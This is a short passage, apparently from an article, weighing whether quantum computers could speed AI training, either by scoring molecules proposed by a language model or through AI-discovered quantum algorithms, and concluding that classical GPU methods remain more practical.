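AI agents could also use quantum computers as tools, both during and after training. For example, a language model might propose molecules, and a quantum computer could calculate their properties to provide a reward. But at the earlier estimate of about eight results a day for a fast superconducting machine, scoring 10,000 attempts would take more than three years. That could still be worthwhile for a few valuable chemistry problems, but it would be far too slow for the general training of a language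 model.

The most powerful route would be for AI to discover a quantum algorithm that greatly speeds up neural network training. Tomašev and colleagues hope that AI agents will find new quantum algorithms, which is reasonable given the results of 2026. But a system capable of this could also look for better classical training methods, which developers could test immediately on the GPUs they already have. They couldn't run a quantum method until a large enough quantum computer existed.
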